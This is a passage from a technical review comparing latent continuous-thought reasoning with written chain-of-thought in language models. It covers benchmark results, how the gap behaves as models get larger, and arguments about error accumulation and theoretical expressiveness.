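| Text CoT, measured by Zou and colleagues | 15.9% | 122 |
| Latent Thought Flow | 36.9% | 3.3 |
| Text CoT, measured by Koriagin and colleagues | 81.5% | 1,839 |

Zou and colleagues' text baselines average about 120 tokens on every benchmark and model, which looks more like the effect of a length limit than the natural length of the solutions. They also report a low score for CODI, 13.3% on Llama-3.2-1B, where You and colleagues measured 55.2% with a publicly released version.

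Latent Thought Flow scored between 8.1% and 17.3% on MATH, depending on the model, with no text result reported for comparison. It scored 17.2% with the DeepSeek model, which solved 84.6% of MATH-500 in text, using an average of 5,617 tokens. Latent Thought Flow used a single thought. Its length penalty favors short chains, whereas GRPO led the text model in Özeren and Assenmacher's study to produce longer ones.

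Using more thoughts did not guarantee a higher score, though. In the same tests, the latent method CoLaR used about 60 thoughts per MATH problem and averaged 8.5%, while ReGuLaR, another latent method, used one and averaged 12.0%.

### Latent reasoning with thousands of steps

Text models now do very well on competition problems, even at sizes that fit on a single large server. In *A\*-Thought-V2*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, on about 3,000 worked solutions. Reasoning only in text, the model scored 92.5% on the 2026 AIME, using an average of 25,769 tokens per problem. A 9-billion-parameter model with the same training scored 87.5%.

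Two latent methods approach or exceed such results, and both use thousands of steps. In Soft Latent Thinking, by Koriagin and colleagues, the model has a table of learned vectors (12,288 for the DeepSeek model). At each step it scores every vector, adds random noise, and feeds back a weighted average. The noise makes each attempt different, and because its distribution is known, every step has a probability that GRPO can use. The reasoning ends when the average comes close to the embedding of the marker that closes a written chain, so the length can vary.

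The text baseline here is a fair one, since it also had GRPO. These are the average accuracies for one attempt with the DeepSeek model:

| Benchmark | Text, no further training | Text with GRPO | Soft Latent Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 81.5% | 84.9% | 81.2% |
| MATH-500 | 84.6% | 87.1% | 83.9% |
| AIME 2024 | 30.6% | 31.8% | 28.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 23.0% | 25.3% | 20.5% |

The latent model trails the GRPO-trained text model by 3 to 5 points on every benchmark, and the gap is about as large on grade-school problems as on the AIME. It also scores slightly below the untrained text model, though it comes far closer than Özeren and Assenmacher's model did.

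Koriagin and colleagues claim an advantage for the latent model over repeated attempts. With 32 tries per problem, it found a right answer for 80.0% of AIME 2024, against 76.7% for the text model trained with GRPO, a difference of one problem. On AIME 2025 the latent model reached 56.0% and the text model 46.7%, but GRPO had lowered the text model's score from 53.3%. On MATH-500 the two were level.

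On a second base model, Llama-3.2-3B, latent reasoning solved 39.6% of MATH-500 in one attempt, compared with 48.3% for GRPO-trained text reasoning. In a preliminary run on Qwen3.5-9B, latent reasoning scored 68.4% on AIME 2024, compared with 76.4% for the model's ordinary text reasoning. The latent version averaged 9,288 steps and the text version 23,292, but the text version had not been trained with GRPO, which also shortens chains. On the DeepSeek model, where both versions had GRPO training, the latent version took more steps than the text version on AIME 2024 (10,281 compared with 8,928).

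Soft Latent Thinking loses most of the advantages of continuous thoughts. Its steps are only about 5% faster than ordinary ones, and it needs about as many of them as text chain-of-thought does. Its thoughts also start close to words, because its table is initialized with the embeddings of the tokens most common in mathematical writing.

Xu and colleagues mix the two kinds of reasoning. Their method, A\*-Thought-V2, represents each step of a written solution as a point and measures whether the move from one step to the next heads towards the solution. Steps that do stay in text. Those that head away from it, which are more often checks, corrections and changes of approach, shrink to one latent vector each. Here is how it compares with text models fine-tuned on the same solutions:

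| Benchmark | 9B, text | 9B, mixed | 27B, text | 27B, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 91.9% | 96.9% | 91.9% | 96.7% |
| AIME 2024 | 90.8% | 90.8% | 95.8% | 96.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 83.3% | 90.0% | 94.2% | 93.3% |
| AIME 2026 | 87.5% | 91.7% | 92.5% | 93.3% |

The mixed method matches or beats text in seven of the eight comparisons. The AIME differences for the 27B model are tiny. Each model made four attempts at each problem, so 93.3% versus 92.5% is one more success in 120 attempts. The 9B model's gains on the two later exams are larger.

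The MATH-500 gains are harder to interpret because, before fine-tuning, Qwen3.6-27B scored lower on MATH-500 (70.9%) than on the much harder AIME 2024 (84.2%). Something other than mathematical ability must have lowered its MATH-500 score, perhaps the answer format or unfinished solutions, and the mixed method may have reduced that problem further. Xu and colleagues gave the text models no reinforcement learning beyond what the released versions already had.

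These results show that latent vectors can replace part of a long chain without loss of accuracy, but not that they can do the calculations, because the steps that lead directly to the answer are still written out. The mixed 27B model still averaged 20,623 tokens per AIME 2026 problem.

Coconut used six thoughts, while the text version of the 27B model used more than 4,000 times as many tokens. Much of that text is checking and false starts, so a latent model might need far fewer steps, but nobody has shown a hidden-state model solving AIME problems with only a handful of steps.

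Coconut's sequential training would be very slow with thousands of thoughts. Soft Latent Thinking avoids this by starting from a model that already writes long solutions. It generates a latent chain once, stores the vectors, and feeds them back in when it updates the weights, much as text training reuses a written solution.

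## Does the gap close as models get larger?

On GSM8K, the share recovered by latent reasoning has mostly fallen as models get larger. This is evidence against the possibility that continuous thoughts have done poorly mainly because most tests used small models. Model size might have explained the poor results because text CoT itself emerges mainly in large models, according to earlier work cited by Shen and colleagues. If latent reasoning developed in the same way, its recovered share would rise with model size.

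### Four sizes of model

Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025) report the longest series of measurements in *SIM-CoT*. They trained GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and Llama models with up to 8 billion parameters on the equations of GSM8K-Aug. Their method, also called SIM-CoT, adds step supervision to CODI. During training only, a second network has to reconstruct each written step from a continuous thought. Fan and colleagues report the same scores for the first three sizes.

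| Model | Text CoT | No-CoT | CODI | CODI with SIM-CoT | CODI's recovered share | SIM-CoT's recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 42.7% | 19.1% | 42.0% | 42.6% | 97% | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 58.4% | 28.8% | 52.7% | 56.1% | 81% | 92% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 71.5% | 38.3% | 60.8% | 62.3% | 68% | 72% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.7% | 39.5% | 61.1% | 64.1% | 67% | 76% |

CODI nearly matches text chain-of-thought on GPT-2, but trails it by 5.7 points at 1 billion parameters and 10.7 at 3 billion. The gap then stops growing and is 10.6 points at 8 billion. With SIM-CoT, the gap shrinks from 9.2 points at 3 billion parameters to 7.6 at 8 billion.

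Larger models are not worse at latent reasoning in absolute terms. Subtracting the no-CoT score from each of the others shows where the trend comes from:

| Model | Points added by text CoT | Points added by CODI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 23.6 | 22.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 29.6 | 23.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 33.2 | 22.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.2 | 21.6 |

CODI adds 22 to 24 points whatever the size of the model. Text chain-of-thought adds more in the larger Llama models than in GPT-2, so CODI's gain is a smaller share of the gain from text.

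CODI's accuracy rises by 19.1 points from the smallest model to the largest, and the no-CoT baseline rises by 20.4. CODI's improvement is therefore about what one would expect from larger models being better at answering immediately. Answering immediately depends on how much of a problem a model can solve in a single pass through its layers, which is a different ability from using continuous thoughts. The larger models got much better at it without gaining any more from their continuous thoughts.

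### Other methods on larger models

KaVa, a method from Kuzina, Whatmough and colleagues (2025), in *KaVa*, gives the latent positions a more detailed target than CODI does. A transformer stores vectors called keys and values for every position, which later positions use to look back at it. KaVa takes the stored vectors from a written solution, compresses them to 24 entries per attention head, and trains 24 latent positions to match them. Kuzina and colleagues trained it on both equations and full sentences:

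| Model and training format | Text CoT | KaVa | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, equations | 61.6% | 56.5% | 5.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, equations | 73.2% | 65.7% | 7.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, sentences | 53.2% | 55.7% | −2.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, sentences | 68.4% | 60.0% | 8.4 |

Fan and colleagues use lower text baselines, and against them KaVa's gap on equations grows from 1.9 points to 5.8. The gap widens with either set of baselines. With sentences, KaVa goes from a small lead over text to a clear deficit.

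PCCoT, which works like KaVa but isn't trained to match the stored vectors, gains little from a larger model. Fan and colleagues list its accuracy as 49.5% on GPT-2, 54.2% at 1 billion parameters and 54.7% at 3 billion. It is 6.8 points ahead of their text baseline on GPT-2 but 16.8 points behind at 3 billion parameters.

Coconut does even worse. In the tests by Wei and colleagues, its accuracy fell from 36.6% on GPT-2 to 33.2% on Llama-3.2-1B, although the Llama model is about ten times as large. Adding SIM-CoT raised both scores, to 44.8% and 42.2%, but the larger model still scored lower. For Coconut on the same Llama model, You and colleagues measured 21.2%, and Kuzina and colleagues list 45.3% from earlier work. A spread of 24 points on one model means that training details matter a great deal. Even the highest of the three scores is a recovered share of only 47%, lower than any estimate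 for GPT-2.

Hao and colleagues also tried Coconut on larger models:

| Model | No-CoT | Coconut | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 16.5% | 34.1% | 17.6 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 26.0% | 31.7% | 5.7 |
| Llama 3-8B | 42.2% | 43.6% | 1.4 |

Hao and colleagues give no text-CoT results for the two Llama models, so the share of the gap recovered can't be calculated. The gains are small, but the Llama models also trained for less time and used only one continuous thought per written step, compared with two for GPT-2. They trained for three epochs (passes through the data) in the first stage and one in each later stage, while GPT-2 trained for six in the first stage and three in each later stage, then continued to a total of 50. The 3-billion model's no-CoT score of 26.0% also looks low, since Wei and colleagues got 38.3% and Kuzina and colleagues 41.7% from a model of the same size and generation. Hao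 and colleagues suggest that heavier pretraining on text makes larger models harder to convert to continuous thought, but these runs don't test that.

### What else changed with size

GPT-2 differs from the Llama models in much more than size, and is about five years older. Within the Llama family, the gap widens only between 1 billion and 3 billion parameters.

Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model from a third family, fits the trend badly. It is about four times the size of GPT-2 and half the size of the smallest Llama model, so if size determined the recovered share, CODI's would fall between 97% and 81%. Kuzina and colleagues measured 37.5% for CODI, 31.5% for no-CoT and 50.6% for text, which gives CODI a recovered share of 31%. They took most of CODI's settings from the 1-billion-parameter Llama model and retuned only the learning rate, so better tuning might help. KaVa's recovered share varied much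 less across models, at 81% on the same Qwen model, 83% on Llama-3.2-1B and 76% on Llama-3.2-3B.

The latent budget is another possible cause, because none of these comparisons gave the larger models more thoughts. Wei and colleagues may have given them fewer. They report that CODI generated an average of 13.2 tokens, including the answer, on the 1-billion-parameter model and 7.2 on the two larger ones. This drop coincides with the largest fall in SIM-CoT's recovered share. But CODI's gap also grows when the budget stays about the same. Shen and colleagues used six thoughts on the 1-billion model and came within 6.0 points of text. Kuzina and colleagues used roughly as many on the 3-billion model, judging by their count of forward passes, and fell 12.2 points short.

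The text models' solutions also stayed about the same length, averaging between 25 and 28 tokens at all four sizes, yet the benefit of writing out the reasoning grew by about 10 points from GPT-2 to the 3-billion-parameter model. Larger models made better use of the same amount of text, but CODI's continuous thoughts showed no similar improvement.

The fine-tuning method could also hold larger models back. CODI and KaVa use LoRA, which freezes a model's original weights and learns a correction to each weight matrix it is applied to. The correction is the product of two thin matrices whose shared dimension, the rank, is 128 in these experiments. For a square matrix with d rows, the correction has 2 × 128 × d adjustable numbers, compared with d² in the original matrix. In GPT-2, where d is 768, that is a third as many. The fraction shrinks as models get wider, so a larger model has proportionally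 less freedom to adapt to a new kind of input.

LoRA doesn't seem to hurt text reasoning much. Kuzina and colleagues used the same LoRA setup throughout, and their 3-billion-parameter text model reached 73.2%. But that model had already been trained to process words, whereas a latent model has to learn to process its own hidden states. LOTUS, which stays close to text chain-of-thought at 3 billion parameters, updates every weight. It also differs from CODI in its architecture and training signal, so its success can't be credited to full fine-tuning alone.

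Larger models also trained for fewer epochs. Wei and colleagues trained CODI for 40 epochs on GPT-2, then for 10, 8 and 6 on the Llama models, from smallest to largest, and cut the learning rate to a thirtieth of its original value. They made these changes to prevent overfitting and unstable training. The changes may have been right for each model, but they gave the largest one the least training in using continuous thoughts.

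All these models were trained on GSM8K-Aug, which may explain why the gap levels off at 8 billion parameters. Text CoT and no-CoT accuracy also level off there, gaining only 0.2 and 1.2 points over the 3-billion model. The fine-tuned 8-billion model scores below Meta's own figure for the 3-billion model. The dataset's short equations probably limit the larger model's text reasoning, and a better text baseline might show that the gap is still growing.

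### A larger latent model or a smaller text model?

A larger model uses more computation, which a developer could use for written reasoning instead. *On Recent Results in LLM Latent Reasoning* (Arike, 2025) reviewed several early designs. A reader posting there as nostalgebraist asked how latent models compare with ordinary ones given the same computation, and how the answer changes as computation grows. The reader saw little evidence either way, and pointed out that anyone with enough computation to add latent reasoning to a model could build a bigger ordinary model instead.

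The scores from Wei and colleagues allow a rough comparison. Multiplying a model's parameters by the number of tokens or thoughts it generates gives an approximate cost for producing an answer:

| Model | Accuracy | Parameters × tokens (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, text CoT | 58.4% | 25 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, CODI | 60.8% | 22 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, text CoT | 71.5% | 83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CODI with SIM-CoT | 64.1% | 58 |

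The 1-billion text model and the 3-billion latent model use about the same amount of computation and score about the same. At the next size up, the text model uses 44% more computation and scores 7.4 points higher. These figures exclude the computation needed to process the question, which is greater for a larger model, so including it would shift the comparison towards text. The larger latent model also needs more memory. On these figures, using a larger model that reasons in vectors is no more efficient than using a smaller one that reasons in text.

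### Why these results can't predict frontier models

CODI's measured gap at 8 billion parameters is smaller than the trend across smaller models predicts. In Fan and colleagues' comparison of three model sizes, CODI's gaps are 0.7, 5.7 and 10.7 points, from smallest to largest. A line fitted to these gaps against the logarithm of model size predicts a gap of roughly 13 to 15 points at 8 billion parameters, depending on whether it is fitted to all three sizes or only the two Llama models. Wei and colleagues measured a gap of 10.6 points at that size.

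The fourth model size doesn't make it much easier to predict the gap for larger models. With 1,319 test problems, sampling of the problems alone gives each score a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the small changes between 3 billion and 8 billion parameters could be noise. The data are consistent with a gap that is still growing slowly, has leveled off, or has begun to close.

Frontier models also differ from these models in ways that extrapolating by size can't capture. They have had extensive reinforcement learning to produce long written solutions, and they solve nearly all of GSM8K, so the benchmark can show little advantage for text. Changing the method can also matter more than size, as LOTUS shows at 3 billion parameters.

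Xu and colleagues' 27-billion-parameter model did about as well as text chain-of-thought on competition problems. But it mixed continuous thoughts with written steps, so this result doesn't show whether a large model could do the whole calculation in continuous thoughts.

### Short problems show no such trend

The widening gap on GSM8K doesn't appear on every test. SVAMP is a set of 1,000 elementary word problems that take at most two operations, and about 1.2 steps on average. Wei and colleagues tested the same models on it without further training:

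| Model | Text CoT | CODI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 41.6% | 41.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 65.7% | 60.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 71.0% | 73.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.1% | 78.1% |

CODI trails text chain-of-thought at 1 billion parameters but leads at 3 billion and 8 billion. Its lead depends partly on a weak text baseline, since Kuzina and colleagues got 78.0% from a 3-billion-parameter text model and 72.4% from CODI. This 5.6-point gap equals the one Shen and colleagues found at 1 billion, so neither set of results shows the gap widening between those sizes.

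The results on GSM-Hard, which uses larger numbers, look more like those on GSM8K. Between 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, CODI's gap grew from 2.0 to 2.7 points in the tests by Wei and colleagues, and from 2.8 to 6.6 points between the 1-billion result of Shen and colleagues and the 3-billion result of Kuzina and colleagues. Latent reasoning thus seems to fall further behind text chain-of-thought in larger models mainly on problems that need several calculations in a row.

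## Do errors build up when a long exact calculation is never written down?

Latent reasoning falls furthest behind text chain-of-thought on problems that need several calculations in a row. One proposed reason is that small errors in the vectors build up from step to step. Zou, Xiong and Liu (2026), in *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought*, argue that choosing a token throws away any small error in the hidden state, while a continuous thought carries the error into the next step.

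### How choosing a token removes an error

In the grass problem, suppose a text model has just written "2/.5=" and its hidden state gives "4" a probability of 90%. A small disturbance might lower that to 80%, but "4" would still be the most likely token, so the model would still write it and its next input would be exactly the same embedding. Zou, Xiong and Liu prove that disturbances too small to change the top token at any step leave the whole written chain unchanged.

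With a continuous thought there is no choice of token, so the disturbed vector itself becomes the next input. Zou, Xiong and Liu treat each thought as a function of the previous one, h_k = f(h_k−1), plus some random noise. The growth of the error depends on L, the largest factor by which f can stretch the distance between two vectors. If L is 1.1, two slightly different thoughts can end up at most 10% further apart after each step. Their formula for the expected squared error after M steps is:

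expected squared error = (1 − L^(2M)) / (1 − L²) × dσ²

Here d is the number of entries in the vector and σ² is the variance of the noise in each entry, so dσ² is the squared error that one step adds. The rest of the formula is a multiplier:

| L | Multiplier after 6 steps | Multiplier after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.8 | 5.3 |
| 1.0 | 6 | 50 |
| 1.1 | 10.2 | about 65,600 |

The size of the error is the square root of these figures. With L at 1.1, the error after 50 steps is about 256 times what one step adds. With L at 0.9, it never exceeds 2.3 times that amount, however long the chain. The argument is therefore strong only if the model amplifies errors. Even then, errors grow little over the six thoughts that Coconut uses, reaching only 3.2 times what one step adds when L is 1.1.

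### Do these models amplify errors?

The proof gives only an upper limit, because L describes the worst case and most errors may grow less or even shrink. The formula also leaves out that each Coconut thought depends on the question and all the earlier thoughts, and that the numbers in the question stay exact throughout. Elsewhere in the paper, Zou, Xiong and Liu assume that the thoughts settle into a bounded region, where errors can't grow without limit, and their plots show the six thoughts moving closer together.

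Duraipandian, Boyane and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems*, looked for signs of amplification in GPT-2 models with six thoughts. They divided the distance between each pair of consecutive thoughts by the distance between the previous pair and took the logarithm, so a positive value means the distance grew. CODI's values were near zero or negative, while Coconut's spiked sharply above zero at one step. Adding SIM-CoT's step supervision removed Coconut's spike and made CODI's values more negative.

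These results fit the argument fairly well. In the GPT-2 tests by Wei and colleagues, Coconut trailed text chain-of-thought by about 6 points on GSM8K, while the three models without a spike either came within a point of it or did better. But four models are a small sample, and step supervision affects much more than stability. The measure also follows a single run, so it doesn't directly show whether two nearly identical runs would diverge.

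A more direct test comes from visual reasoning, where each latent vector has a known correct value. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) describes feeding a model the correct vectors for the first few positions and then letting it continue alone. At the seventh position, the cosine similarity to the correct vector (1 would mean the same direction) was 0.48 if the first six vectors were correct and 0.43 if the model had produced them itself. Errors therefore carried over even without added noise. But the model's first vector, which no earlier latent errors could have affected, also scored only 0.48, so most of the mismatch was already present at the first position.

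### What happens when researchers add noise

Zou, Xiong and Liu tested their argument on two GPT-2 models, one reasoning in text and one trained with Coconut's curriculum. They added random noise during reasoning and measured accuracy on 330 GSM8K problems. The text model's accuracy held steady up to a threshold, then dropped sharply. The latent model's accuracy began to fall at the smallest amounts of noise. Its accuracy fell more slowly on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles, which fits the idea that calculating exact numbers takes more precision than choosing between named concepts.

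*Learning When to Think Aloud in Latent Reasoning* includes a similar test on Llama-3.2-1B, in which a model that writes some of its tokens withstood noise better than Coconut did.

The first experiment, however, added noise at different points in its two models. In the text model, the noise entered the top hidden state just before the model chose a token, and that state is used only to make that choice. In the latent model, it entered the vector that becomes the next input. The text model's resistance to small amounts of noise therefore follows largely from where the noise was added. A text model also passes on vectors in its stored keys and values. Choosing a token doesn't remove errors from those vectors, and the experiment added no noise to them.

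A larger problem is that an ordinary run has no injected noise and almost no randomness. The errors that matter come from imperfect learning, when the model computes something slightly different from what the problem needs. These errors need not be random or independent, so the formula could underestimate them. When L is 1, the squared error grows in proportion to M if the errors are independent, but in proportion to M² if they all point the same way. The noise test shows that the latent model is fragile, but not that this fragility causes its mistakes in normal use.

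Other ways of disturbing the thoughts give different results. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) reports that targeted changes to Coconut's thoughts had little effect, while changes to the tokens in text chain-of-thought had a large one. If a model makes little use of its thoughts, errors in them can't affect its answers much.

In *Rethinking Fixed-Horizon Latent Reasoning*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) inserted the word closest to the current thought partway through a latent chain on ProsQA, then let the model continue. This supposed remedy for accumulated errors markedly delayed the model's progress towards the answer, while a random change of similar size to the vector had little effect. A token discards alternatives as well as errors, and the alternatives seem to be useful on this puzzle. The model had also not been trained to receive a word at that point, which may account for part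 of the delay.

### Low certainty does not prove a small margin

Zou, Xiong and Liu also give a theoretical reason why continuous thoughts should be fragile. They define a model's certainty, I, as the probability of its most likely token. The decision margin is the difference between the scores of the two most likely tokens before softmax. Noise has to overcome this margin to change the choice. They prove that:

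margin ≥ log(I / (1 − I))

The margin is at least 4.6 at a certainty of 0.99 and at least 0.4 at a certainty of 0.6. The latent model's certainty on GSM8K was between 0.2 and 0.5, so Zou, Xiong and Liu conclude that its margin must be minimal.

That doesn't follow, because the formula gives only a lower limit. Below a certainty of 0.5 the limit is negative, which tells us nothing because a margin can never be negative. Suppose the top token has a probability of 0.4 and 600 others have 0.001 each. The certainty is only 0.4, but the margin is log(0.4/0.001), or about 6.0, which is more than the formula guarantees at a certainty of 0.99.

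The measured certainties also come from a single GSM8K problem, about selling duck eggs. The model never has to turn a continuous thought into a word, so the word probabilities may be a poor measure of how precisely the vector encodes a number.

### Text has errors that build up too

Choosing a token removes an error only if the error is too small to change which token is chosen. Otherwise, the model writes a wrong number and uses it in later steps. A model that writes "2/.5=5" in the grass problem will then divide 12 by 5, whereas a continuous thought might still have kept some trace of the correct value, 4.

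These mistakes accumulate in long chains. Suppose each token has a 99% chance of being right and any wrong token spoils the answer. A 25-token chain then succeeds 78% of the time, but a 250-token chain succeeds only 8% of the time. Long text solutions work because a model can check its steps and write corrections. A chain therefore needs some way to recover from errors, and choosing tokens provides only part of that.

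If errors in continuous thoughts were the main problem, extra thoughts should lower accuracy, but the evidence for this is mixed. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026) reports that accuracy on GSM8K generally rises with the number of latent steps. Özeren and Assenmacher's model collapsed at 64 thoughts, but it had trained with only six.

Chen and colleagues found that models often reach a correct answer and then lose it. They tested versions of Coconut, CODI and SIM-CoT on GPT-2 and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Stopping each problem at the first thought that gave a correct answer raised accuracy, though this gives the model several chances to be right. For a more practical test, they trained a small predictor to estimate from the thoughts so far how much progress remained, and used it to decide when to stop. Accuracy rose in every setting,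 with the largest gain for Coconut on GPT-2, from 71.7% to 78.9% on the arithmetic benchmark MultiArith. The method also cut latent computation by up to 29%.

This is better evidence than the noise test that later steps do damage, because nobody added noise to the vectors. But it doesn't show that small numerical errors are the cause. In the ProsQA experiments, some correct answers became wrong during late thoughts and some wrong ones became correct, with little net gain. That looks more like a model switching between candidate answers than a steady loss of precision.

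### Short problems, long problems and large numbers

The error argument predicts a larger gap on longer problems. Fan and colleagues list results for four benchmarks. The solution lengths below are averages for the 3-billion-parameter text model in *Learning When to Think Aloud in Latent Reasoning*:

| Benchmark | Tokens per written solution | Text CoT, 1B | CODI, 1B | Text CoT, 3B | CODI, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
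| SVAMP | 14.5 | 65.7% | 60.6% | 71.0% | 73.3% |
| MultiArith | 17.6 | 96.7% | 95.0% | 98.3% | 98.7% |
| GSM8K | 28.5 | 58.4% | 52.7% | 71.5% | 60.8% |
| GSM-Hard | 35.7 | 13.9% | 11.9% | 17.0% | 14.3% |

At 3 billion parameters, CODI matches or beats text chain-of-thought on the two benchmarks with short solutions and trails it on the two with long ones. We would expect this if errors build up over long unwritten calculations, but at 1 billion parameters CODI also trails on the problems with short solutions.

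The benchmarks differ in more than length. MultiArith is too easy to reveal much at 3 billion parameters, where the no-CoT baseline already scores 88.7%. Nearly half of SVAMP's questions contain numbers that the solution doesn't need, so they test whether a model can ignore irrelevant information. Such numbers are rare in GSM8K-Aug, and *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* gives this mismatch as the likely reason its latent model lags on SVAMP.

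*Learning When to Think Aloud in Latent Reasoning* reports that on Qwen3-1.7B, a newer model, Coconut trailed text chain-of-thought by 12.1 points on SVAMP and 8.9 on GSM8K. SVAMP problems take only about one calculation, so errors carried from one calculation to the next can hardly explain the larger gap on SVAMP.

GSM-Hard comes closer to a test of precision, because it differs from GSM8K only in its larger numbers. In one question, Marie spends $3,299,286 on food and the solver has to work out how many pizzas she bought. At 3 billion parameters, CODI scores 85% as high as text chain-of-thought on GSM8K and 84% as high on GSM-Hard. At 1 billion, it scores 90% and 86% as high. With GPT-2, CODI's actual score on GSM-Hard is 9.4%, and text's is 9.0%. Larger numbers therefore don't hurt CODI much more than they hurt text.

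Large numbers do hurt Coconut more than text on Qwen3-1.7B, where Coconut's score drops from 87% of the text model's on GSM8K to 69% on GSM-Hard. This text model solves 36.5% of GSM-Hard, much more than the weaker text models, so Coconut has more room to fall behind. The weaker text models also have trouble with large numbers. A chain of bare equations gives the result of each multiplication or division without the intermediate steps, so writing the equation doesn't help the model calculate the result.

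Multiplication allows a cleaner test, since the number of digits determines the amount of work. Deng and colleagues used iCoT to train a separate GPT-2 Small model for each length:

| Digits in each number | Tokens in the written steps | Accuracy without written steps |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 46 | 100% |
| 5 | 74 | 95% |
| 7 | 148 | 95% |
| 9 | 246 | 99% |

Accuracy doesn't steadily decline, even though the written version of the calculation grows more than fivefold. At 11 digits, however, the model could no longer drop all the written steps. When it kept some of them, it still got more than 70% right and ran four times as fast as when it wrote out every step. Deng and colleagues attribute such failures to limited model capacity.

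These models have no continuous thoughts, so errors can pass only from layer to layer and through the answer as the model writes it digit by digit. Even so, the result shows that a long exact calculation doesn't have to be written down. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) reports that a model trained this way had learned to combine digits that are far apart in the problem, while a model with ordinary fine-tuning had not. Another model, trained in a way that encouraged these connections, reached perfect accuracy without seeing any written steps. Ordinary training failed because the model didn't learn the procedure, not because it couldn't keep the numbers precise.

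### What vectors can calculate in principle

*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2025) proves that exact calculation in vectors is possible and can take fewer steps than in text. Xu and Sato represent a problem as a network of calculations, with arrows from each result to the calculations that use it. The network's size is the number of calculations, and its depth is the length of the longest chain in which each calculation depends on the one before.

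In a problem from GSM8K-Aug, 30% of a company's 600 employees got a promotion, 10% got a bonus, and nobody got both. The task is to find how many got neither. The solution is 600*30/100=180, 600*10/100=60, 180+60=240 and 600-240=360. If each equation counts as one calculation, the size is four, but the depth is three because the first two equations don't depend on each other.

Xu and Sato prove that text chain-of-thought can solve such a problem in a number of steps proportional to its size. Latent reasoning needs a number proportional only to the problem's depth, provided the model is large enough, because one vector can hold several results at once. It saves no steps on the grass problem, since each of the four equations needs the previous result.

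The more general result concerns inputs of length n and (log n)^k reasoning steps. With that many steps, latent reasoning can solve exactly the problems in the class TC^k, which are those that circuits with a polynomial number of gates and a depth of about (log n)^k can solve. Text with the same number of steps can solve only problems in the smaller class TC^(k−1), assuming the two classes differ.

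Text has the advantage on some problems that need random sampling, such as estimating how many solutions a logical formula has. A text model can choose tokens at random to try many cases, while the latent models in this theory are deterministic. Grade-school mathematics doesn't need random sampling.

The proofs allow only limited precision and round the result of every operation, yet the calculations are still correct. So keeping results in vectors doesn't necessarily make errors build up. But the proofs show only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. They also limit each intermediate result to a fixed set of symbols, which are easier to tell apart than arbitrary numbers.

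Xu and Sato also trained models on formal tasks, including arithmetic expressions. For latent reasoning, they used looped transformers because these were easier to train than Coconut. On arithmetic, the looped model scored 43.7% with two loops, 99.4% with four and 99.7% with eight, so adding loops did not reduce accuracy. Text chain-of-thought scored 48.2% with 32 steps and 82.5% with 64. With 64 steps, text did slightly better on two of the other tasks. None of these tasks requires the model to work out the calculation from a word problem, and unlike Coconut, a looped transformer reprocesses the whole input on each loop.

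### Choosing from a list that contains no words

Text is both discrete and written in words. If discarding small errors is what helps, other discrete steps should work too. Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?*, built a model whose reasoning steps are discrete but are not words:

1. A program turns each written solution into an image, and an encoder from the text-recognition model DeepSeek-OCR2 compresses the image into a short series of vectors.
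2. Each vector is replaced by the nearest entry in a learned list of vectors, called a codebook.
3. The codebook entries join the language model's vocabulary as new tokens, and the model learns to predict them in the same way as words.

Choosing a codebook entry removes a small error, just as choosing a word does. When Chang and colleagues build the codebook, they add noise before picking the nearest entry. They report higher accuracy than earlier latent methods on five mathematics benchmarks, with reasoning up to 20 times shorter than the written solutions.

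This supports the idea that discreteness helps, but the earlier methods are weak baselines. In the results that Chang and colleagues list for Qwen3-4B, Coconut scores 16.9% on GSM8K and CODI 7.3%, both below the 27.4% of a model trained to answer immediately. Text chain-of-thought scores 83.1%. Discrete codes also make training easier, because every step has a known target and a probability that reinforcement learning can use. Either advantage could explain the better accuracy, even if discrete codes don't remove errors.

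### Writing only the important tokens

VITAL, the method introduced in *Learning When to Think Aloud in Latent Reasoning*, adds a small network that determines after each step whether the model writes a token or feeds its hidden state back.

To create training examples, VITAL uses a separate model to rate the importance of every token in a written solution. It keeps the top fifth of tokens in each step and replaces each stretch of text between them with one continuous thought. One example asks how much longer a car must travel to cover 1,000 miles after six hours at 80 miles an hour. The equations are 80\*6=480, 1000-480=520 and 520/80=6.5. The shortened version keeps "\* 6", "- 480" and "6.5", so the model writes the first intermediate result but not the second, 520.

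A comparison on Qwen3-1.7B shows that the choice of tokens matters:

| Tokens the model writes | GSM8K | GSM-Hard | Average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (text CoT) | 69.1% | 36.5% | 71.3% |
| Most important (VITAL) | 64.1% | 30.1% | 65.4% |
| Random selection | 62.8% | 28.2% | 64.1% |
| Least important | 59.2% | 25.1% | 62.1% |
| None (Coconut) | 60.2% | 25.3% | 62.0% |

Writing the least important tokens barely helps, so interrupting the latent chain with tokens is not enough by itself. VITAL closes about 44% of the gap between Coconut and text on GSM8K, and about the same share on GSM-Hard. In a related test on solutions in full sentences, numbers made up a much larger share of VITAL's written tokens than of ordinary text solutions.

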